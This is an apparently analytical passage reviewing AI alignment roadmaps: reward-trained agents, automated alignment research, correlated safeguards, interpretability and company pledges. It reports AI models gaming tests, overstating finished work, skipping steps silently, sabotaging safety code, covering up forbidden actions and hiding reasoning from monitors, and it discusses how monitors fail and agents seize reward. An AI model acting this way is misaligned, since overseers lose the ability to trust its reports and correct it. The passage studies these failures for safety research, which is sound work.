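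Byrnes answered with an example in which an agent's owner controls a reward button. She tells the agent to earn a billion dollars, and presses the button only after a waiting period, when she has seen the money in her account and checked that nothing improper happened. She can judge the result without understanding the business. The agent learns to do real work and she gets rich, but it wants the button pressed, and Byrnes compares her to someone who controls the only supply of an addictive drug. The arrangement lasts until the agent can take the button from her.

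The commenter conceded that this was possible, though he thought an agent that earned so much without ever seizing the button would be a very hopeful sign. The example shows that an agent can be useful without having good aims, at least for work whose results people can check. The example requires an agent that can learn from rare rewards that come long after its actions, which Byrnes thinks any AGI will be able to do.

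### How much time physical experience buys

Silver and Sutton list the slowness of physical experiments, such as drug trials, as a safety benefit because it "may provide a natural brake" on self-improvement. This could be a reason to expect that faults will appear in time to be fixed, but Silver and Sutton don't claim that the delay will leave enough time to correct a misaligned agent. Anyone who cites them for that is adding a premise.

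The need for physical experience slows only the progress that depends on it, and much of the progress described in the same essay doesn't. AlphaProof generated its hundred million proofs by interacting with a proof checker, which is software. A mathematician writing one proof an hour without sleeping would need more than 11,000 years to produce as many. The essay also describes agents that run code, operate computers and learn from a materials simulator. Self-improvement also consists largely of writing and running programs. Pachocki (September 2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he strongly expects the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and he was describing research on computers.

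When feedback is slow, people learn about faults late, just as the agent does. If a health assistant gives advice that damages the heart after ten years, neither its reward function nor anyone else will register the damage until then. Time helps only if people learn about a fault faster than the harm grows. Silver and Sutton acknowledge a related problem on the same page: agents that act on their own for long periods give people "fewer opportunities" to intervene.

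Physical mistakes are also harder to reverse. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robots that revise their own learning, notes that rolling back a bad update restores only the computational state. Reinstalling the crêpe robot's earlier software, for example, would not undo a spill of hot butter. The review therefore recommends setting limits on trials before a robot tests a change. It also describes a system in which 91% of the later attempts that a saved program judged successful had actually failed. A robot that relied on such a program would keep practising its mistakes, even if it learned slowly.

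The physical-time claim is still useful in a narrower form. An agent that designs drugs can't skip the trials, which regulators can stop. An auditor should accept the claim for plans whose dangerous steps are physical and ask for a different reason for other plans.

### Copying people and pursuing reward

Nearly all the evidence that capable AI behaves well comes from language models, and Byrnes thinks it doesn't transfer to the agents Silver and Sutton describe. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he asks why an AI does something competent. He says the answer for a language model is "99%" that a person would have done it in similar circumstances, while for an agent that learns from reward, it is 99% that the action is part of a plan the agent wants to carry out because of its past rewards.

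Training on text teaches a model to reproduce what it observes, so a model that has seen a certain letter come next will produce that letter. People can learn from what others do without copying it. Somebody who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but she joins it only if she wants some or wants to fit in. An agent trained on reward alone wouldn't automatically copy what it saw either, and it would lack the wish to fit in, so it could learn everything about how people behave without ever acquiring a reason to behave that way.

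How much a passed test shows about an AI's safety depends on what the AI learned from. Byrnes makes this point with pie charts, and the example here uses invented numbers. Suppose a developer has 1,000 possible versions of a chatbot. Of these, 600 behave well and always would, 10 behave well until they have an opportunity to do something terrible, and 390 misbehave openly. The developer tests them all and discards the 390. Every remaining version passes, but 10 of the 610 are still treacherous, so testing has not changed the ratio of 60 safe versions to each treacherous one. That ratio came from human text, in which people who act kindly are seldom hiding a murderous plan. An agent that never learned from human text doesn't start with such a ratio, so its good behaviour in tests would be much weaker evidence that it is safe.

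Byrnes supports the 99% figure with guesses about how likely a model is to produce a hard mathematical proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ for an untrained model, 0.1% after training on text, 1% after tuning on ratings, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Measured in powers of ten, training on text accounts for 47 of the total gain of about 49.5, or 95%. A user would see training on text take the model from hopeless to one success in a thousand, and the later stages take it to almost one in three. Both measures are correct, but the second is more relevant to safety because it shows how much a model's conduct can change in a stage that rewards success. Byrnes concedes that the rule may stop holding as companies do more reinforcement learning, and says people should then worry more about language models.

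The case against Byrnes starts with how far language models have come. On Doom Debates in February 2026, the interviewer, Liron, who shares much of Byrnes's pessimism, said that coding agents had changed his view slightly. He had expected that an AI asked for a cup of coffee would want to take over everything in sight to make sure of getting it. Instead, the agents worked hard for a while, stopped, and waited for the next instruction. Byrnes replied that a later, more powerful type of AI will have a different disposition. He also said that language models struggle in areas no human has explored, although he admitted that their power would have surprised him. By September, Pachocki was describing reasoning models that carry out research projects and are starting to push the boundaries of science. If models that begin as imitators can reach AGI, the kind of agent Byrnes fears may never become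 important.

More reinforcement learning has not made every new model worse, either. Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, thanks to methods OpenAI had long been developing. But he also describes the weakness Byrnes would predict. A model that gets aligned thoughts from its training on text can learn to bend them to suit the goal if it is then trained enough on very hard objectives. He says OpenAI probably saw an example of this in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

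Whether evidence from current models applies depends on the roadmap. A company that scales up language models can reasonably cite the good behaviour of its current ones, though with less confidence the more its training relies on reward. Silver and Sutton can't cite that evidence for an agent that is meant to move beyond human data. For the same reason, their critics can't cite a chatbot that cheats as direct evidence of how such an agent would behave.

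Some early evidence comes from language-model agents that keep learning after release. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that these agents became less safe even when their experience was benign. Giving them experience of refusing requests reduced the unsafe behaviour but also made them refuse too often. The experiments covered a limited range of tasks and far less time than the months or years Silver and Sutton have in mind.

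### Cheating in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's o3, a language model trained by reinforcement to work through problems before answering, cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one run, o3 was supposed to speed up a program but instead found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in under 1% of runs. METR suggested that the rates might differ because the model could see how the research tasks were scored. The same model can therefore look honest or dishonest depending on the test, which is a problem for any plan to fix faults as they appear.

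A November 2025 Anthropic study examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to trick coding tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to those tricks. As expected, the model learned to cheat. At the same point, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

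The researchers then tried to repair the model. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem solved. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked much better. It still cheated, but mostly didn't pick up the other bad behaviour. The set-up was partly artificial because the researchers supplied the documents about cheating, but the study still supports both sides. The obvious fix hid the problem in chats without removing its cause, while iteration found a better fix, though on a model that could not resist it.

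Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) reports that the better fix has not ended the problem in practice. Its author mostly used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often on long, difficult tasks without supervision. The models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, they quite often cheated and did not make this clear. When asked to reproduce a published experiment, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it, though it immediately admitted this if the author asked whether it had followed all the instructions.

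Having a second AI check the work helped less than one might hope. Reviewers sometimes believed a misleading write-up even when told to look for exactly that kind of cheating, and they could rate runs that cheated above runs that achieved more. The author's impression is that AIs are improving faster at making their work look good than at the work itself, especially where it is hard to check. A tidy list of completed items can therefore hide problems, as the quiet dashboard does in Wentworth's example.

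This is one expert's experience, and Redwood Research gives no failure rates. The author says that his unusually hard tasks probably make the problems more common. He attributes the behaviour to a jumble of habits that earned good scores in training, not to plotting by the models. He also saw improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and gives about a 70% chance that the particular problems he describes will be greatly reduced within a year. But he thinks it very likely that similar ones will persist in work that is very hard to check, where experts disagree and no program can mark the answer. So he expects iteration to succeed only in roughly the cases where the first condition holds.

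OpenAI has looked for hidden faults mainly by reading the model's written reasoning. The company tries not to reward or penalise that reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and the company has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

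He also gives an example of a system learning a lesson too narrowly. During the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed the rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had been taught. Pachocki, whose company made iterative deployment a principle, concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

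## Plans in which AI systems align or check other AI systems

OpenAI has planned since 2022 to have AI systems do much of the alignment work that Pachocki says no lab has finished. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that nobody knew how to align AI at every level of ability, and that finding a way was probably very difficult. They aimed instead to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and to leave the remaining alignment research to it.

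### OpenAI's plans of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI's 2022 plan had three parts: training models on human ratings, training models to help people rate work that is hard to judge, and finally training models to do alignment research. The second part was necessary because people can't find every flaw in a large program or a scientific paper, so a model might learn to tell its raters what they want to hear. OpenAI had some evidence that this help works. When a model wrote critical comments on its own summaries, people who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average.

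In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and solve the core problem within four years. They would use AI to help judge the first automated researcher's work during training, then search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods caught the worst cases. OpenAI promised the new team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but disbanded the team less than a year later.

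Training misaligned models on purpose is a real test, because it could show that the detection methods don't work. The plan also has an argument that an auditor can write down:

1. People can align a first AI researcher without AI that is better than they are.
2. They can tell whether its research is right.
3. The research is ready before anyone builds the more capable system that needs it.
4. That system can do the same for its successor, and so on up to superintelligence.

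All four premises are essential, and the last one has to hold many times in a row. If each handover had a 95% chance of going well, ten handovers would all go well only about 60% of the time.

### The window

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates premise 3 in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* by comparing the most powerful system a developer has built with the "safety range", the level of ability that the developer knows how to make safe. The developer has to keep its systems within this range as they become more capable. Automated alignment research is supposed to raise the safety range quickly, but it can only start if some system is both good enough to help and within the range.

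OpenAI's 2022 plan admits that the least capable model that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it isn't properly aligned. OpenAI hoped this wouldn't be the case, because a research assistant can be narrower than a general-purpose system and doesn't need free access to the internet. Critics reply that autonomy and long-term planning make an AI researcher both useful and dangerous.

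Even a harmless assistant could leave too little time for alignment work by speeding up capabilities research. Leike conceded this in a March 2022 post quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*. People doing experimental alignment work spend most of their time on the same tasks as other machine learning researchers, so a system that can do one kind of research can probably do the other. Both would then speed up, and the plan's success would depend on which sped up more.

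We now know that part of the window exists. According to Leike, who now works at Anthropic, Claude was writing almost all the research code for alignment work there by January 2026, and this caused no disaster. But people can check code more easily than any other part of research.

### Why checking might be easier than doing

Premise 2 depends on the idea that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. Leike has defended this idea for years, including in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Sudoku shows why it is plausible, since someone who could never solve a puzzle can check every row of the completed grid in a minute.

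*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) divides research into crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, and fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, while judging whether an experiment on a small model tells us anything about a much more capable one is fuzzy. Human judgement on such fuzzy questions may be systematically wrong. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, think alignment has more fuzzy tasks than ordinary AI research does. For example, a company can measure whether a new model is better at coding, but it can't safely release a model to find out whether it will cause serious harm.

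Carlsmith is more hopeful about much of the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he compares many alignment experiments to biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of judging results. He expects companies to work out how to check such experiments because they will want to automate those sciences too. This leaves the more conceptual alignment research, which he likens to philosophy and futurism, where that record is worse.

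Training an AI on approval makes its work harder to check than a person's because, as Wentworth argued about chatbots, it leaves the mistakes that raters overlook. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI may make errors no person would make. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being examined. Even if a company followed the plan honestly and its AI researchers had no bad intentions, such errors could still lead it to conclude that a dangerous system was safe.

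### Aschenbrenner's default plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked with OpenAI's Superalignment team for a year, published the best-known version of the plan in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to automate AI research and go from roughly human level to far beyond it, perhaps in less than a year. Human ratings would stop working during that transition. If a system wrote a million lines of code in a language it had invented, a human rater wouldn't know whether the code contained a backdoor.

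He proposes to cross the gap in two stages. In the first, people align systems that are somewhat better than they are, using several methods at once:

- **Assisted checking.** A second AI points to the suspicious line, and a person looks at it.
- **Generalisation.** People train a model to be honest on questions they can check, and study when it stays honest on the rest.
- **Reading the model.** Researchers look for internal signs of lying, or read its written reasoning.
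- **Attacks in the laboratory.** Researchers plant faults in a model and see whether safety training removes them.

In the second stage, millions of copies of these systems work out how to align the far more capable ones.

Aschenbrenner's best argument is that the first automated researchers would be easier to supervise than a superintelligence. He compares supervising a superintelligence to a first grader supervising someone with a doctorate, and supervising the first automated researchers to a clever high school student doing so. Those researchers would also resemble present systems and would probably still reason in English. There is some evidence that a weaker supervisor can be useful across a gap of this kind. When Aschenbrenner and his colleagues at OpenAI used the small model GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4, GPT-4 did better than GPT-2, though not as well as it could have if trained on correct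 answers.

The argument supports the first stage much better than the second. The experiment tested whether a model could learn a task from a poor teacher, and GPT-4 had no reason to resist. Aschenbrenner himself asks how anyone could trust alignment research by systems whose own alignment was in doubt. He wants developers to put off training on long-term results as long as possible, because it is likely to produce unwanted long-term goals. But customers would pay well for an AI that can run a business, and a company would build one by training it on long-term results.

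For the second stage, he says people would need trustworthy measurements and leaders willing to give up speed, among other things, and that no lab had shown much willingness to slow down. This is a gap in the plan, but he is open about it and doesn't claim that the second stage will be safe. He gives the first stage a "pretty reasonable shot", says the second one keeps him up at night, and describes muddling through as in some sense a terrible plan. People who cite the chapter as a reason not to worry leave out what he says about the second stage.

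He also wants defences in case alignment fails, such as computers with no connection to the outside world, constant monitoring, and models that never learn dangerous biology. He expects these to allow more room for mistakes, but not to contain a true superintelligence.

### Leike and Hubinger on the evidence so far

Leike and Evan Hubinger both work at Anthropic and think its current models are fairly well aligned, but they disagree about how much we can infer from that.

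In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Leike says he was getting nervous in early 2025. Companies had scaled up reinforcement learning, and the resulting models lied, cheated on tests and blackmailed people in experiments. He wrote a worried memo that "didn't age well". His main evidence for this is automated auditing. One AI puts the model under test in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that the model could prevent by harming somebody, and another AI judges the model's behaviour. Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025. After some simple additions to the training data, the rate of the worst behaviour in such situations fell to essentially zero.

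A model might behave well only because it recognises the test. Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests. The final model recognised tests less often and also behaved better. If recognising tests were the main reason for its good scores, we would expect it to have behaved worse.

Leike agrees that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and says his team made little progress in 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks. He argues that people can leave that problem to a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. They can read its work because it is in their own field. If people could eventually have solved the problem, the model can too. It may lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying, but it could try many more ideas and repeat the interesting results.

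In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from late 2025, Hubinger responds to this kind of optimism by arguing that developers have met only the easy versions of the problem. People can still understand what models do, and misaligned models have been easy to catch because they write down their bad reasons. His main worry, as it was in early 2024, is training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company, because this would reward an agent for gaining money and influence. In early 2024 he gave such training a 20 to 25% chance of being catastrophic. Companies had barely started it by late 2025, so he thinks the good results since his estimate are little evidence about its risk.

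He supports automating alignment research but gives four reasons people can't leave the hard problems to AI. AI may still need a lot of human help when those problems arrive. The automated researcher has to be aligned, which might require solving some of them first. People who haven't worked on a problem can't tell whether an AI is making progress on it. And in a race, the AI may not have time to finish.

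Leike and Hubinger disagree mostly about the order of events. Leike's plan has a good chance if ordinary training produces an AI researcher as good as people before anybody needs the long-term training that Hubinger fears. If producing such a researcher requires that training, people will have to solve the hard problem themselves. Neither has evidence about the order, though Leike can point to steady improvement in the models that already help him.

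The audits also miss some faults that matter a great deal in a researcher. A model that refuses to blackmail anyone can still produce misleading research. Opus 4.5 was the best of the Anthropic models Leike compared, but according to Redwood Research, it is also one of the models that skipped parts of experiments without saying so.

### Dickens's objection to trying it at all

Michael Dickens calls this plan "alignment bootstrapping" and thinks it is a bad one whatever the details. He argues that companies are relying on AI because they don't expect to solve alignment themselves, which leaves them with a problem of unknown difficulty, an untried method, and no second chance if it fails. He compares them to a space agency that hasn't discovered metal and is encouraged because its wooden rockets are now made of oak instead of maple.

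This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident in the plan. It is a weaker reason to prefer another plan, because every way of aligning a superintelligence would be new. Dickens would prefer a worldwide halt until somebody can show that it is safe to go on. A company might answer that its rivals would carry on with worse methods. He thinks that answer is wrong but respectable, and he complains that companies leave it out of their official plans. They could also say there that the risk is unacceptable and that they would support a halt.

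He also doubts that companies will use the window if they get one. They already employ many people and assign only a small share of them to alignment, so he expects them to do the same with their AIs. One answer is that a constant share might be enough. If 5% of a company's effort goes to alignment today and AI multiplies all its work by a hundred, the alignment work grows a hundredfold too. But that is enough only if alignment doesn't get harder even faster, and nobody knows whether it will.

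### What AI researchers achieved in 2026

Several teams tested premises 1 and 2 this year by giving AI agents research tasks. The results depended heavily on whether a task came with a score.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) tested leading AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The original papers' authors judged the results and rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. But they know the subject far better than an ordinary reviewer, and they had no doubt about the verdict.

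Agents that choose their own questions have a similar weakness. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026), a coding agent repeatedly produced complete papers with no human input on the research. AI reviewers rated the papers borderline or better for a workshop but below main-conference standard, and gave them low marks for novelty.

Companies report much more automation in their own work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a rather vague instruction. Anthropic said in June that people made less than 10% of the decisions about its research direction. These reports are compatible with the rejected papers, since a few decisions can determine whether the rest of the work was worth doing.

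Two trials tested automated alignment research itself. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the problem that Aschenbrenner had worked on, which is how to train a strong model using only a weak model's judgements. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(trained model − weak teacher) / (model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

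For example, if the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and a strong model trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a method that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 of it within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents could submit as many answers as they liked, and they used this to cheat in ways the researchers had not predicted. They kept the luckiest of many runs, and worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Their best method also worked on new mathematics and coding problems. But when the researchers tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

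*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to fix ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). The agents proposed training methods for small open models and saw only the resulting scores. Their best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for gaming rewards) of the gap to a perfect score. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

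Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues say, because each researcher submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

The part closest to the companies' plans had a slightly weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for only about 2,400 examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to improve scores on the same kind of automated audit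 that produced this result.

So AI can already do useful alignment research when there is a reliable score to improve. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is shifting from generating ideas to designing tests. This helps the case of Leike, who says his field has made progress measurable in many areas. It doesn't answer Bowkis and colleagues, because deciding whether a test measures what we care about is one of the fuzzy tasks they meant.

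### Three alarms and one socket

Companies usually respond to doubts about any one method by promising several. This works if the methods are independent, meaning the failure of one doesn't change the chance that another fails.

Suppose somebody sets three alarms, each of which fails one night in ten. The chance that all three fail on the same night is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, if they fail independently, and 10% if they always fail together. 10% is the maximum, because all three can't fail more often than any one of them does.

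Most real cases lie in between. Say all three alarms are plugged into the same socket, and the power goes out on 2% of nights. To fail 10% of the time overall, each alarm must fail on about 8.2% of the other nights. The chance that all three fail is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³, or about 2.05%, which is about twenty times the figure for independent alarms. A fourth alarm on the same socket would lower that chance only to about 2.00%. A wind-up clock would help far more, even if it were less reliable than the others, because it doesn't need the socket.

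The same problem affects evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI researchers, each suggesting that the next model isn't scheming. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts at even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper doubles the odds against it. If the papers are independent, the risk of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers tell her nothing, the risk is about 10%, even though nobody has made a mistake in any single paper.

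AI systems that do research are especially likely to fail in the same way, because copies of one model have the same training and blind spots. In the August trial, both the agents and the monitor that approved their code were Claude Opus 4.8. A later check flagged 2.4% of the attempts as cheating, but Claude Opus 4.8 also confirmed those cases, so the figure counts only the cheating that the model detected in its own work.

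### Seven techniques and what they have in common

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) compared seven alignment techniques to see which conditions would defeat more than one of them. Five of the seven conditions they considered appear here. "Yes" means the technique is likely to be vulnerable.

| Technique | Sudden jump in ability | Deception early in training | AIs that collude | Checking no easier than doing | Alignment training that generalises badly |
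|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rate the outputs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An AI rates the outputs by written rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A weak model supervises a strong one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two AIs debate before a human judge | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers find and alter internal patterns, such as one for honesty | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A person divides tasks among weaker AIs and trains a new AI on the results | No | No | No | No | Yes |
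| "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts but doesn't act | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they have nearly the same weaknesses, so a problem that defeats one would probably defeat all three. The last two have fewer weaknesses but would cost much more or produce less capable systems, which gives companies a reason not to use them. Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with changes to internal patterns, because each avoids most of the other's weaknesses. Both would still fail if alignment training generalised badly.

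These are judgements, not measurements, and the paper calls them highly uncertain. A "yes" has no probability attached, and two techniques with the same weakness might fail at very different levels of ability. The paper also contradicts itself on the sixth technique, which the text describes as open to deception and collusion but the table marks as safe from both. An auditor can still use the comparison as a list of causes to look for.

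### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is a good plan to try this on because it openly relies on layers. It proposes two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The first is to build an aligned model, partly through "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge work they couldn't judge alone. The second is to prevent harm even if the model is misaligned, by monitoring it and restricting its access.

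Backing up oversight with a monitor is a better structure than a stack of similar training methods, since the monitor is designed on the assumption that oversight has failed. The relevant number is therefore how often the monitor fails in those cases, rather than its overall failure rate. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. But if the monitor misses half of the cases in which oversight has failed, both fail 5% of the time.

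Some safeguards may fail for the same reason. Amplified oversight and AI monitoring both assume that an AI can help people recognise bad behaviour. If checking work is no easier than doing it, the overseers may reward a subtle fault in training and the monitor may later miss the same fault. If the AI helping the overseers, the monitor and the model being checked all come from the same family, they may also share blind spots or collude. Restrictions on access don't depend on recognising bad behaviour. A model without the password to a system can't use it, however persuasive its reasoning, unless it steals the password or talks somebody into giving it away.

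DeepMind also assumes that AI abilities won't jump suddenly relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them. If that's right, one of the shared weaknesses is less likely, but automated research could increase the effort itself very quickly. People might then have only a few weeks to check the next model, even if abilities rise smoothly relative to effort.

An auditor can therefore ask DeepMind to train a model with a fault that amplified oversight misses, and to measure how often the monitor catches it. Catching 90% of ordinary faults wouldn't show that the monitor works as a second line of defense, because it matters most for the faults that amplified oversight misses.

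## Pledges of resources, future research and stopping points

Google DeepMind's monitor and its limits on access are mechanisms, since each gives a reason why harm would not happen. In a roadmap, the developer also makes pledges, such as to spend a certain amount on safety, find a particular research result, or stop at a given point. The landlord's fire door is a mechanism because it would keep smoke off the back stairs, but his promise to fit one next month is a pledge, which he could keep with a door that doesn't close properly and lets smoke through.

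A safety argument often needs both. Safe Superintelligence's argument needed a pledge to hold back when its methods were not good enough, and a mechanism for telling when that was. An auditor can put four questions to a pledge:

1. **Is it measurable?** Two people with the same facts should agree on whether the developer kept it.
2. **Who checks it?** It also matters what the checker may see and publish.
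3. **What happens if the developer breaks it?**
4. **Who can change it?**

The tenant can see whether there is a door, and if her lease lets her withhold rent, a broken promise costs the landlord money. But if he can rewrite the lease whenever he likes, the other three answers matter little.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The pledge set no yearly amounts. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 million hours of chip time by that day, so that the pledge came to 20 million hours. The company could provide 5 million a year, or nothing for three years and all 20 million in the fourth, and keep its promise either way. The pledge also excluded any compute secured later. If OpenAI had secured a billion hours in total by 2027, the team's share would be 2%.

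OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. On 21 May, Fortune (2024) reported that about six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work said it had never received the promised computing power, only far less. In its announcement, OpenAI had named nobody to check the pledge and set no penalty for breaking it, so the only check on it came from anonymous sources.

Before the team closed, OpenAI could have answered that three of the pledge's four years remained. Afterwards, it could have used the same amount of computing power for alignment elsewhere in the company, though outsiders would have needed figures to confirm this. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge in full, that would have supported only the premise that researchers had enough computing power to try the plan. It would not have shown that AI can align its successors.

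### The hope of reading a neural network like source code

Research results are harder to promise, because nobody can decide to make a discovery. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network, is an example. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described the hope of reverse-engineering language models, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable code. In a passage quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), they wrote that "if this were possible", it could help to explain safety problems and perhaps even anticipate those of models not yet built.

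Anthropic's interpretability team has now moved away from that aim. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team used to concentrate on fully understanding how models work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

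Part of the reason for the change is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable safeguard, a problem Pachocki described at OpenAI. Anthropic has the same problem with Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Somebody also has to investigate why models have tried to cover up forbidden actions.

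Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. That two leading teams gave up the same priority is fairly strong evidence that the full account will not arrive soon, but it doesn't show that the account is impossible. Goodfire recently argued that individual neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. As testingthewaters notes, the company found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

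Elhage and colleagues made no promises, but their hope becomes a problem when a roadmap treats it as a premise. Hubinger and colleagues relied partly on tools for inspecting a model's internals to rule out deception, and Aschenbrenner listed such tools among his methods. An auditor should now ask whether such a plan needs a full account of the model or only a monitor that catches many problems. Existing tools are much closer to the monitor, which can miss some problems.

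### When Anthropic would have stopped

A conditional safety policy contains rules of the form "if our models can do this, we must have that safeguard first". It lets a company keep developing models while they are weak and decide in advance what would make it stop. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability.

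By May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also covered cases where a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready. The company would then act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, changed the policy much more. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to doing the latter on its own. The current version, 3.4, of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one company paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. It also promises to keep to the industry standard where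 it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

The difference is large for AI that could automate research, or greatly speed it up, in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself.

| Danger | What Anthropic thinks a frontier developer should show | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse or theft by other states | A strong argument that even teams backed by leading states won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe | Complete ambitious research projects on security |
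| Insiders | A strong argument that even employees with the most access, including the chief executive, can't use the models to do much more harm | Keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems |
| The models' own aims | A strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves | Assess the models' behaviour systematically, and test the methods of assessment |

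The middle column sets out the safety case required. The right-hand column mostly lists tasks, and Anthropic could complete them all without being able to make any of the arguments in the middle column. Anthropic will also publish risk reports, with review by at least one outside party, but these could show that a danger remains.

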